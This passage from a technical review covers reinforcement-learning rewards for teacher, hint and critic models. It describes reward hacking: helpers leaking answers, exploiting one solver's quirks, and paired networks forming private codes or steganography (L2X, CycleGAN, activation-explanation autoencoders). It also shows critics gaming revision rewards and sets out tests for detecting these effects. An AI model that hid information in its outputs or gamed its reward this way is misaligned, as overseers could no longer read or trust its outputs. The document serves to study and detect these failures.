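Newer papers question whether difficulty is the right thing to reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) trains a model to use tools on images. It argues that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is. A question can confuse the solver without giving it practice in using tools. *CompassPlay* (2026) proposes rewarding a problem writer based on the direction in which its tasks move the solver.

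Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measure the solver's improvement directly. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a teacher and a student, and a set of competition problems, each of which the model failed on all 128 attempts. The teacher writes practice problems with answers but never sees the competition problems, so it can't leak their solutions.

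At each step, the teacher writes four sets of 64 problems. Four separate students train on each set for ten updates and then attempt 64 of the hard problems, whose answers are known. The reward for a set X is the average gain:

$$R(X) = \text{accuracy after training on } X - \text{accuracy before}$$

The students then go back to their starting point. When the average reward over three steps exceeds 0.01, the best set's median student becomes the new starting point, so the teacher has to find problems that help a stronger student. That threshold is smaller than the gain from solving one more hard problem out of 64, so the method needs many students to tell real gains from luck.

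For the final test, Sundaram and colleagues trained new students on different practice problems together with half of the hard problems, and tested them on the other half. The table gives the percentage of hard test problems that a student solved at least once in 32 attempts, with the standard deviation across training runs. MATH and HARP are two collections of competition problems.

| Practice problems | MATH | HARP |
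|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 |
| Plus 128 from a teacher rewarded for learnability | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 |
| Plus 128 from a SOAR teacher | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| Plus 128 written by people, from MATH | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 |

The SOAR teachers did better on average, and more consistently, than the teachers trained with a learnability reward. The averages are limited evidence, because there were only three learnability teachers and one of them produced problems that taught students almost nothing. But the SOAR teachers' problems were also more varied. A score that estimates the number of distinct ideas among 128 problems was about 35 for the untrained model, 32 to 35 for the SOAR teachers, and 11 for the learnability teachers. The learnability reward rose smoothly throughout training while the variety of those teachers' problems fell.

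Choosing teachers by whether their answers were correct would have favored the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 55.5% of the learnability teachers' answers to be correct, compared with 36.5% of the SOAR teachers' answers. However, more of the SOAR teachers' problems made sense (70.0% compared with 63.5%). Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure of a question matters more than a correct answer when a student is stuck. The comparison can't establish this, because the two sets of problems also differed in variety. A more direct test would be to correct the answers to the SOAR problems and train new students on them.

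The gains are also small in absolute terms. With one attempt per problem, the SOAR teachers' problems raised success on MATH from 0.5% to 1.6%. One SOAR run took 32 high-end GPUs 48 to 60 hours, about 16 to 20 times the GPU time of training one student for the final test, and could involve 3,200 short student trainings. Since 128 problems written by people worked at least as well, SOAR makes most sense in subjects where no such problems exist.

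Even this reward is a proxy. It measures progress after ten or so updates on a sample of hard problems, while the target is lasting ability on problems the student hasn't seen. A teacher could earn it with problems that give only a quick gain, and gets nothing for a problem that prepares the student to learn something much later. There is some evidence that the gains aren't specific to the problems used for the reward. SOAR was also tested on hard problems from OlympiadBench, a third collection that played no part in training the teachers. Practice problems it had selected using HARP raised the share solved within 32 attempts from 6.9% to 12.0%.

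## Outputs that work on only one solver

A helper can raise its solver's score with text that would do little for any other solver. Suppose a question asks which of copper, iron, lead and zinc has the lowest melting point, and the solver tends to pick the first metal named in the hint when it is unsure. The hint "Compare lead with iron, zinc and copper" then steers it to the right answer, lead. A leak checker would probably accept this hint because it doesn't state the answer, but a solver without the habit would gain nothing from it.

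A helper that knows the answer can find such a quirk by accident, when some of its hints name the right metal first and earn higher rewards. Other quirks don't depend on particular answers. For example, a solver may do better on all questions when the prompt has a certain format or contains a certain phrase.

If the solver is also learning, the helper and solver can develop a private code, in which a harmless feature of the text comes to indicate the answer. For example, hints might open with "Consider" when the first option is correct and "Recall" when the second is. The solver would not connect these words with the answer at first, but could learn to do so during training.

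### Three older cases

The clearest examples of private codes date from 2017 to 2021 and come from pairs of networks much simpler than today's language models.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues examined L2X, a method that explains predictions about an image by picking out the pixels that matter. One network receives the whole image and selects pixels. A second network receives only those pixels and predicts the label, and the two are trained together to make that prediction correct. With a single pixel per image, the pair recognized handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy, close to the 97.8% of a network given the whole image. One pixel's brightness can't reveal that much, but the first network can recognize the digit itself and signal it through the pixel's position, by selecting a different one of the 784 pixels for each of the ten digits.

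To expose the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor on images with a random half of the pixels hidden, so that the choice of pixels revealed nothing about the digit. On the pixels L2X had selected, this predictor's accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing. A predictor trained on L2X's own selections would not have worked for this test, because it could have learned the code. In the same kind of test on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, and guessing would give about 50%.

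Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, trained a teacher network to convey concepts to a student network through examples. Training rewarded both networks when the student's guess was close to the concept. In one task, the teacher had to use two points to convey a rectangle. People tend to choose opposite corners. When the two networks trained together, the student found the rectangle, but the points had no clear relation to it. It takes four numbers to describe either two points or a rectangle, so the networks could use almost any scheme for converting one set of numbers into the other. The researchers detected the unclear choice of points by measuring how far they were from opposite corners.

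Milli and colleagues then trained the student first, on random points from inside rectangles, and froze it before training the teacher. The teacher now chose points close to opposite corners. But when the student had the same early training and kept learning alongside the teacher, the examples were no easier to interpret than before.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a third case, in which one network turns aerial photographs into maps and another turns maps into photographs. Training rewarded the networks for producing realistic images and for recovering the original photograph from its map. An ordinary map doesn't contain enough information for that, since photographs with different trees or roof colors can correspond to the same map. The first network learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern.

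Black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photograph, although the map showed the roof as solid gray. Raising the contrast of the map revealed the hidden pattern. Random noise too faint to see ruined the reconstruction, as did JPEG compression. The second network also adapted during training, so that smaller and smaller changes to a map could make it produce a chosen photograph.

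In all three cases, both networks were learning. Most of the helpers described so far work with a fixed solver, which can't learn a new code, so they can only exploit the reactions it already has. When one model trains in both roles, as with Miao and colleagues' image descriptions, the solver can learn a new code.

### Codes in written explanations

Some current systems also train the writer and reader together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, used by researchers at Anthropic to explain activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. The writer describes an activation in words, and the reader tries to rebuild the numbers from the description. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the original, the higher the writer's reward.

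This reward doesn't require the description to be readable, or even to be about the activation's content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the descriptions readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries and by adding a KL penalty. The descriptions still contain false details, though these usually fit the general theme. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text doesn't mention.

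In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether false details can serve as a code, using small models and texts built from templates so that every claim in a description could be checked. Changing one claim at a time showed which claims the reconstruction depended on. In all five runs with standard training, some of these were false. One code used a claim about a detail that came later in the text than the activation. The activation could not have contained that detail, so the pair was using the claim to pass on something else.

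Dingeto then replaced the reader with one trained separately. For the details that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected it, so the new reader was not simply worse at reconstruction.

Evidence from a publicly released pair that describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is more reassuring. The pair's reconstructions held up when the text was paraphrased, though that alone doesn't rule out a code, because a false claim can keep its role when reworded. Dingeto also found that only about 2% of specific claims affected the reconstruction, which leaves little room for a code in them, although the test misses some claims that matter. Most of the score came from the general subject of the text. Dingeto did not test the largest models.

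### Queries that suit one search engine

A helper can specialize even when its solver is fixed, as query rewriters show. In *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Retriever-Specific Query Rewriter with Unstructured Real-World Documents*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a method called RL-QR to train four copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each for a different search engine at the South Korean company LG Uplus. One engine searches images of document pages. The others search document text by keywords, by similarity of meaning, or by both.

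The reward was mainly NDCG@3, which measures how high the target document ranks in the top three results. With one target document, the score is 100 for first place, 63 for second, 50 for third and 0 for anything lower. The table shows the average score for each combination of rewriter and search engine.

| Rewriter | Page images | Keywords | Meaning | Keywords and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
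| None (original query) | 73.84 | 72.90 | 74.09 | 81.93 |
| Untrained | 73.53 | 20.01 | 25.56 | 26.99 |
| Trained for page images | 82.10 | 21.44 | 27.92 | 27.07 |
| Trained for keywords | 41.30 | 79.66 | 56.43 | 72.39 |
| Trained for meaning | 42.29 | 10.28 | 71.02 | 65.45 |
| Trained for both | 77.60 | 74.61 | 72.76 | 81.20 |

With the page-image search engine, the rewriter trained with that engine raised the score from 73.84 to 82.10, while the rewriters trained with the keyword and meaning-based engines lowered it to about 42. We can't attribute the whole gap to the training engine, because the page-image rewriter also trained on different queries. The keyword and meaning rewriters trained on the same queries, and with the keyword engine they scored 79.66 and 10.28 respectively, so the engine used in training made a very large difference.

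Specialization doesn't explain every low score. The page-image rewriter did badly on all three text engines, but the untrained model did too, so training on page images did not cause those failures. Much of what the other three rewriters learned was to avoid the damage an untrained rewriter does. On the last two engines, none of the rewriters beat the user's original query.

The rewriter trained for both keywords and meaning beat the original query or came within 1.4 points of it on every engine, including the page-image engine it had never used. This is a small example of training against several solvers at once.

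The page-image rewriter also learned to write queries that repeated nearly the same sentence several times and kept adding that something "must be expanded". One query about covering a home camera for privacy said that the camera cover function, the method for covering the camera and the connection to the app all needed to be expanded. On average, the rewriter lengthened queries about page images from 191 to 504 characters. Cha and colleagues don't report whether the odd phrase contributed to the higher score. Removing it and repeating the searches would be a simple test.

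### Advice that helped other solvers

Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic, Caddie, whose results are evidence that a helper can learn from one solver and still be useful to others. The solver was an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and the agent's weights stayed fixed. The critic began as a copy of the same model. Its reward was the agent's eventual pass or fail, with a penalty of −1 for advice in the wrong format.

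The main test was MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining two to four pieces of evidence. The agent searches 20 passages supplied with the question in one version and Wikipedia in the other. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a separate critic for each version. In the tests, the agent decided when to ask the critic for advice, up to three times per question. The table gives success rates on 200 questions, with eight attempts at each.

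| Solver | Supplied passages, alone | With critic | Wikipedia, alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 21.56% | 46.88% | 10.38% | 21.13% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44% | 41.63% | 19.94% | 20.75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63% | 55.94% | 26.69% | 27.50% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56% | 51.00% | 20.06% | 26.25% |

With the supplied passages, an untrained critic raised Qwen3-4B's success rate only to 23.25%, so nearly all of the gain came from training. The three solvers not used in training gained between 9 and 13 points. Kimi K3 is the most informative of them because it comes from a different company and is less likely to share a Qwen model's quirks. With Wikipedia, the other two solvers gained less than a point each, well within the margin of error.

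The critics also helped on other tasks. Polezhaev and colleagues tested both critics with two solvers on difficult web searches and on customer service for a shop and an airline. The average success rate was higher with a critic in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the other, Qwen3.8-27B's success on web searches fell from 48.83% to 44.53% with the critic trained on supplied passages. This drop could be chance, since there were only 64 questions.

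It could also reflect a difference between the solvers. When Polezhaev and colleagues studied the other critic's advice on the same task, the small solver tended to stop searching too early, and the larger one tended to keep searching after it had found the answer. A critic that learns to send the small solver back for more evidence could therefore distract the larger one.

Advice can closely fit a particular version of a solver. In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B directly on the questions with supplied passages, which raised its success rate without a critic to 49.69%. The original critic then added 2.00 points, while a new critic trained with the improved solver added 13.88. The improved solver probably no longer made many of the mistakes that the original critic had learned to correct, which could explain the difference without any quirk or code.

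### When the best advice is the answer

Polezhaev and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable for short tasks that need no further information. The critic may be able to solve such a task itself, and training then favors a correct solution over good advice, for the same reason it favored the hint stating the answer. This happened in their mathematics experiment.

The need for tools makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. In one of the web searches, the agent had to find the title of a research paper. It had already found the title when it asked for help. Caddie had been told not to complete the task, but it advised the agent to return the final answer and then gave the full title. The advice was still useful, because in a matching attempt an untrained critic told the agent to check an irrelevant detail, and the agent never gave a valid title.

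### What transfer can prove

Testing a helper with a new solver separates some of these explanations but not all of them.

| Source of the gain | Likely result with a new solver |
|---|---|
| Private code | The gain disappears |
| Quirk of the training solver | The gain disappears unless the new solver has the same quirk |
| Stated answer | The gain remains if the new solver often fails alone |
| Advice that corrects a weakness | The gain remains if the new solver has the same weakness |

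Kimi K3 could not have learned a code during Caddie's training, so its gain of 12.44 points is strong evidence that the critic's advice did not depend on one. The gain is much weaker evidence about whether the critic gave away answers, because Kimi K3 can understand "The answer is 10,000" as well as any other solver can.

Polezhaev and colleagues argue that a critic that writes solutions will transfer poorly to other solvers, but this depends on how good the other solver is. Suppose a critic solves 60% of problems and every solver copies its solutions. A solver that gets 40% alone would gain 20 points, and one that gets 80% alone would lose 20. We should therefore expect a critic that has become a solver itself to transfer successfully to weaker solvers.

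Failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the new solver may make different mistakes or may not need the advice, as was probably the case for GPT-5 with the Kalamang adviser in Advisor Models.

Strange wording is weak evidence of a private code, because it can work on several models. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find prompts of two or five tokens for fixed language models. One prompt for changing the sentiment of a sentence was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Requiring fluent prompts lowered the score for how much of the original content the rewritten sentences kept from 72.1 to 52.4.

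For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Deng and colleagues used the same prompt for every review, so it couldn't carry the answer to any particular one. Prompts found with one model often worked on another. Those found with RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, gave 88.2% accuracy on that model and 89.9% on a larger version. Transfer from large models to small ones was worse. Prompts found with GPT-2 large fell from 88.1% to 69.6% on GPT-2 small, where prompts found with the small model itself reached 80.5%. (These figures follow the labels on the published chart, which match the text of the paper. The chart's caption reverses them.)

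Such prompts work even across different types of model, so the models must share some reactions that people don't have. A helper could learn to exploit those reactions too, and its gains would carry over to new solvers even if its text made no sense to people.

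## Critics that change answers without judging them

The solver answers a question, a critic reads both and writes a comment, and the solver answers again after reading the comment. Some first answers are already right, so a good critic has to recognize them and avoid prompting the solver to change them. But designers often reward the critic based only on the second answer, and the critic can then learn to get the solver to keep or change its answers without learning which ones are wrong.

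### Three rewards for the same revision

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, compared three rewards of this kind. Let r(y) be the grade of the first answer and r(y′) the grade of the revision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The revision reward is the second grade, and the change reward is the difference between the two:

$$r_{\text{refine}} = r(y') \qquad\qquad r_{\Delta} = r(y') - r(y)$$

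The correction reward pays mainly for mending a wrong answer:

$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{wrong, then right} \\ 0.2 & \text{right, then right} \\ 0 & \text{wrong after revision} \end{cases}$$

In an invented example, a solver gets 60 of 100 first answers right. If a critic tells it to change a wrong answer, it finds the right one 30% of the time. If told to change a right answer, it switches to a wrong one 40% of the time. The table shows the results for three critics and the value of each reward per answer.

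| First answer, then revision | Critic always says "keep" | Critic always says "change" | Critic judges correctly | Revision reward | Change reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 60 | 36 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, wrong | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 40 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the 100 answers, the critics earn these totals:

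| Reward | Always "keep" | Always "change" | Judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 60 | 48 | 72 |
| Change | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| Correction | 12 | 19.2 | 24 |

All three rewards are highest for a critic that judges correctly. But a critic that can't yet judge can raise its reward quickly by giving the same advice every time, and which advice works better depends on the reward. If p is the chance that the first answer is right, advising a change raises the expected revision reward only when 0.3(1 − p) > 0.4p, or when p is below 43%. The correction reward gives a fifth as much for keeping a right answer, so advising a change raises the expected reward when 0.3(1 − p) > 0.08p, or when p is below 79%. A critic that can't tell which answers are right has to use p = 60% for all of them, so it should always say "keep" under the revision reward and always say "change" under the correction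 reward.

The change reward favors the same advice as the revision reward because the critic can't affect the first answer's grade. If training compares several critiques of the same first answer, subtracting that grade has no effect on training. GRPO would also cancel the correction reward's lower values for right answers, because it rescales the rewards in each group. Critique-RL uses a related algorithm, RLOO, which doesn't rescale them.

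### Conservative and aggressive critics

Xi and colleagues first tried the three rewards on grade-school mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in both roles and the solver's weights fixed. With the revision and change rewards, the critic became conservative, and the solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but corrected few additional wrong answers. With the correction reward, the critic was aggressive, and the solver corrected more wrong answers but kept changing right ones to wrong ones. Each reward made the critic more accurate at judging one group of first answers, either the right ones or the wrong ones, and less accurate at judging the other.

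This is roughly what one would expect from the invented example, since the solver got 66% of these problems right alone. But the rewards have another weakness, because a solver can ignore bad criticism. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had a Gemini model review its own answers to 100 olympiad problems, without any training. It rejected 18 of its 52 right answers. In 15 of these cases it then gave the same answer again, and in the other three it switched to a wrong one. Under the revision reward, each of the 15 mistaken rejections would have earned a full point, the same as accepting the right answer.

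Critics trained only on the solver's results judged answers poorly on test problems. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter model on competition problems (MATH) and grade-school problems (GSM8K). Retroformer and CTRL, two earlier methods, reward the critic for the solver's results.

| Critic | MATH, final answers right | MATH, verdicts right | GSM8K, final answers right | GSM8K, verdicts right |
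|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90% | | 66.03% | |
| Trained on example critiques | 44.24% | 66.51% | 69.14% | 76.34% |
| Retroformer | 44.54% | 65.11% | 70.51% | 77.59% |
| CTRL | 46.14% | 69.29% | 70.58% | 76.71% |
| Critique-RL | 48.60% | 82.80% | 75.89% | 87.44% |

The solver got 36.9% of the MATH problems right, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right 63.1% of the time. Retroformer's critic was two percentage points more accurate.

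### Rewarding the verdict

Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the first answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, whatever the solver does next. In the second, it also earns the revision reward:

$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1 r_{\text{verdict}} - \beta_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The KL term keeps the critic close to its version from the end of the first stage so that it doesn't lose its ability to judge.

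On MATH, the first stage raised the share of correct verdicts from 66.51% to 78.68%, but final accuracy rose only from 44.24% to 45.90%. The second stage raised it to 48.60%. Skipping the first stage but keeping the verdict reward in the second gave 47.6%, so rewarding correct verdicts at all may matter more than rewarding them first. Removing the verdict reward and KL term from the second stage gave 47.3%. These differences are small, and Xi and colleagues reported the best results from each run.

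GPT-4o also checked 600 critiques that had led the solver from a wrong answer to a right one. It found the critique's verdict correct in 96.2% of cases and rated 93.3% of the critiques as high in quality. The sample includes only cases where the solver's first answer was wrong and the critique led it to fix it, so it can't show how often the critic faults right answers.

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives even clearer evidence that good verdicts don't guarantee useful advice. Training a 14-billion-parameter critic on example critiques raised its verdict accuracy on hard competition problems from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Only 14.4% of the solver's first answers were right, so a critic that labeled every answer wrong would have scored 85.6%, unless the researchers balanced the test set. The critics often located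 an error without explaining how to fix it.

RefCritic's reward adds the share of successful revisions to the verdict reward, but only when the first answer was wrong and the critic called it wrong. After the critic had first trained on verdicts alone, 300 more steps with this reward brought the solver to 21.2%, compared with 19.6% when the critic continued to train on verdicts alone. The critic gets no credit for a lucky revision after a mistaken verdict, but the reward can still credit useless advice after a correct verdict if the solver finds its own mistake.

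### Did the criticism cause the improvement?

A solver may do better after a critique simply because it gets another attempt. In a further test, Xi and colleagues used a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the solver, with university-level mathematics and science questions from TheoremQA. The solver got 21.63% right alone and 29.00% after comments from the CTRL critic, whose verdicts were correct only 21.25% of the time. A critic that called every answer right would have been about as accurate. Critique-RL's verdicts were correct 51.13% of the time, yet the solver's final accuracy was only 1.38 points higher than with CTRL. Most of the gain therefore probably came from something other than sound judgment, such as the second attempt.

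*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) measured this effect in pairs of models where one drafts an answer and the other reviews and rewrites it. In one pair, GPT-4o mini got 33.3% of graduate-level science questions right, and Gemini Flash's revisions raised this to 87.4%. But Gemini Flash got 89.9% when it answered the questions without seeing the drafts, so the 54-point improvement came from using a stronger model. On programming problems, revising a weaker model's draft gave worse results than starting from an empty code template.

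Criticism without content can still help if the solver has learned how to respond to it. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained the solver rather than the critic, using stock comments that challenged the answer, asked for a check or expressed approval. The comments were chosen at random, so a challenge was no evidence of a mistake. The reward used the same four cells as the table above: 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, 0.6 for keeping a right answer and −0.1 for staying wrong. Before the researchers added a separate model to settle the final answer, a 9-billion-parameter solver's revisions were 6.43 points more accurate than its first answers, averaged over three sets of science questions. A critic paired with that solver would get credit for this gain even if it wrote only "Are you sure?"

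*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that an explicit self-critique step improved revisions in most settings by more than its extra tokens could explain. To reward a critic fairly, though, designers need to separate its contribution from what the solver would have done without it.

### Paying for advice that the solver uses

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) try to do this for creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. They call the solver the "actor", and an actor-conditioned critic is trained to suit a particular solver. The critic's reward, TAIScore, is an overall score from 1 to 10 given by a language model that reads the instruction, first draft, critique and revision. Before giving this score, the model rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the solver followed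 the advice, whether that aspect of the text improved, and whether the critique and revision stayed true to the instruction.

Suppose a critique says a story's ending is rushed. If the revision has livelier dialogue but the same ending, the critique should earn little reward, even though the story is better. Whether it does depends on the judge, because no formula sets the score to zero when the solver ignores the advice.

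A critique can also be accurate but too demanding for the solver. For a story about martial arts, a judge rated a 32-billion-parameter critic's comments at 9.00 out of 10 and an 8-billion-parameter critic's at 8.33. The larger critic's comments called for coordinated changes to the symbolism, the rival's motives, the climax and the ending. The solver, which also had 8 billion parameters, made only isolated parts of these changes and scored 3.50 for following the advice. It scored 8.75 for following the smaller critic's comments, which called for simpler changes such as adding a rival.

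Kim and colleagues gave the same solver different kinds of feedback on the same drafts to measure how much the critique itself contributed. The drafts averaged 72.33 on a writing test.

| Feedback | Gain in writing score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| TAIScore critic's comments on a different draft | 0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
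| Critic rewarded for the quality of its critique alone | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for a better revision | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | 2.78 |

Trying again without any critique gained 0.97 points, about a third of the TAIScore critic's total gain. The rest depended on comments about the particular draft, since comments meant for another draft did worse than no comments. Beyond the 0.97 points, the TAIScore critic added 1.81 and the critic rewarded for better revisions added 1.14, so rewarding better revisions did teach useful criticism, but less of it.

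The comparison doesn't prove that the difference came from assigning credit more accurately. The reward for better revisions had only three values, for worse, equal and better. If all four critiques in a group led to better revisions, the critic learned nothing from them, whereas TAIScore could still rank them. A finer scale can't be enough by itself, because the reward for critique quality had one too and produced a smaller gain. A fairer test would reward revision quality on a ten-point scale.

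TAIScore also depends on the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 800 of the same examples and agreed with the training judge on 77.9% of the pairs that both ranked, where guessing would give 50%.

The TAIScore critic worked best with the solver it was trained for. Kim and colleagues trained three critics, each for a different solver, and used their comments to produce training data for one of the solvers, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The critic trained for that model raised the model's writing score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for a critic trained for a smaller Qwen model and 2.29 for one trained for a small Llama model. An untrained, general-purpose critic with 120 billion parameters raised it by 3.08 points, more than either critic trained for the other solvers.

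### A revision reward that worked

CTRL, the method of Xie and colleagues, used only the revision reward in its reinforcement learning and produced a useful critic of computer programs. The critic and the solver were both Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. The table gives percentages of all the solver's programs for a set of competition problems, after one revision.

| Critic | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after revision |
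|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 7.88% |
| Untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After training on example critiques | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

The solver also got a second attempt with the untrained critic and improved by only half a point, so the extra attempt explains little of this gain. Of the programs that were correct at first, the solver broke 38% after comments from the critic trained on examples, and 11% after the critic was trained with reinforcement learning. The solver also fixed more incorrect programs, so the critic had not merely become conservative.

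The supervised first stage probably explains why CTRL avoided the worst of the problem that Xi and colleagues describe. Xie and colleagues matched their instructions for the example critiques to each program's test results. They recommended brief praise if the program passed every test and a fresh start if it failed them all. If it failed only some, they supplied the failed test with the expected and actual outputs. They then trained the critic to write such critiques without seeing the results.

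This stage did not raise the pass rate, but it produced most of the critic's improvement in judging. The critic's average F1 score, which accounts for false alarms and missed cases across both verdicts, rose from 61.19 to 68.55. Reinforcement learning added only 0.55, because the score for one verdict rose from 41.26 to 45.02 while the other fell from 95.54 to 93.19. Xi and colleagues first trained their critics on examples selected by whether the revision succeeded, and their version of CTRL gained less. They also used much smaller models and a different subject, so the first stage may not fully explain the smaller gain.

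CTRL's critic also raised GPT-4o's pass rate on the same competition problems from 20.61% to 23.03%, although it had not trained with GPT-4o. On newer problems, GPT-4o did worse with the trained critic (33.39%) than with the untrained one (35.36%). On those newer problems, 16.61% of the Qwen solver's programs ran out of time after the trained critic's advice, compared with 10.54% of its first attempts.

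## Tests that tell real help from a raised score

Developers can find out why a helper raises the score by changing one thing at a time, such as the text, the solver or the problems, and measuring again.

| Test | Procedure | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Give the solver the same problems without hints | A helper that adds nothing | The reason for a gain |
| Placebo | Replace each hint with unrelated or shuffled text of equal length | Gains that any extra text would bring | Leaks and codes |
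| Deletion | Delete every statement of the answer and rerun | Stated answers | Reworded answers and codes |
| Blind reader | Ask another model for the answer, showing it the hint but not the question | Answers in any readable form | Codes the reader hasn't learned |
| New solver | Give the hints to a solver that took no part in training | Codes and many quirks | Stated answers |
| New problems | Use problems that the helper can't solve | Helpers that pass on their own answers | Quirks that work on any problem |
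| Wrong hint | Point the hint at a chosen wrong answer and count how often the solver gives it | Stated answers and some codes | The difference between copying an answer and following a method |
| Inspection | Have people read a random sample | Leaks, errors and odd wording | Rare leaks and most codes |

### Removing or replacing the hint

A fair removal test gives the solver as good a chance alone as it had with help. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave a small Qwen model four attempted solutions to a competition problem and asked for an answer. When all four attempts were wrong, the model was still right 15.5% of the time, but it was right 27.7% of the time when it solved the same problems from scratch. Its correct answers therefore don't show that it combined good steps from the flawed solutions.

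Answers also vary between runs for reasons unrelated to hints. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested two models on 255 puzzles, 40 of which came with hints from the people who had posted the puzzles. Removing the hints lowered the models' scores on those 40 by 10.5 and 15.0 points. On the other 215 puzzles, whose prompts were identical in both runs, accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 answers switched from right to wrong and 9 to 13 from wrong to right. A change on a single puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a hint mattered.

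A placebo shows how much of a gain any extra text would produce. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, trained a 7-billion-parameter helper to suggest up to ten ideas for each mathematics problem to a fixed 32-billion-parameter solver. They tested the helper on 1,000 problems that the solver had failed in all 128 earlier attempts.

| Text given to the solver | Solved at least once in 128 new attempts |
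|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| Ten fixed pieces of general advice | 22.6% |
| Trained helper's ideas for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Untrained helper's ideas | 28.9% |
| Trained helper's ideas | 39.2% |

Ideas meant for a different problem produced about 5 of the 20 points gained, so the other 15 or so depended on ideas that suited the problem. Those ideas could still have helped by leaking the answer, so Labiad and colleagues also had a model check the ideas for correct answers. It flagged at least one idea in 3% of the problems. Even if leaks explained all of the solver's success on those problems, most of the gain would remain.

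The choice of placebo can change the conclusion. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave models written reasoning for multiple-choice questions. In one setting, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning, 84.2% with it and 69.6% with its words shuffled. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic brought almost no gain. A developer who used the shuffled text as a placebo would dismiss more than half of the gain as an effect of extra text, although the words themselves carried useful information.

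A placebo can also lower accuracy. When Farmanfarmaian replaced the four wrong attempts with solutions to other problems, accuracy fell 16.4 points below a fresh solve, and 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer in the irrelevant text. Compared only with this placebo, the wrong attempts would have looked slightly helpful. It is therefore safer to report both the placebo score and the score with no added text.

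### Deleting or changing the answer

Jiang and colleagues applied the deletion test to DeepRetrieval's search queries. A more thorough version also deletes random passages of the same length, to check whether any damage to the text would lower the score. Wang and Wei removed every sentence that declared an answer, which made up 3–11% of the words, and accuracy barely changed. They also cut progressively more of the reasoning from the end, and accuracy fell steadily. A sudden drop would be expected if the benefit came from a concluding statement.

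Deletion works only if it removes every form of the answer. In one of Farmanfarmaian's tests, hiding the final answer of each wrong attempt made no measurable difference, but the same answer could still appear earlier in the reasoning. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) distinguishes direct leaks, which state the answer, from "answer-equivalent" leaks, which state something that determines it. For the odd-number question, "The result is the square of 100" would be answer-equivalent. None of the hints in its audit copied an answer, but some were answer-equivalent, so a search for the answer's exact text would have found no leaks.

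A wrong hint tests whether the solver will adopt the hint's answer. The solver may make mistakes anyway, so the test should count only the mistake that the hint suggests. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) counts a hint as influential if the model switches from the answer it gave without the hint to the option the hint suggests. When Farmanfarmaian replaced the stated answers with other wrong values, the model became 6.8 percentage points more likely to give those values.

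### Readers who cannot see the question

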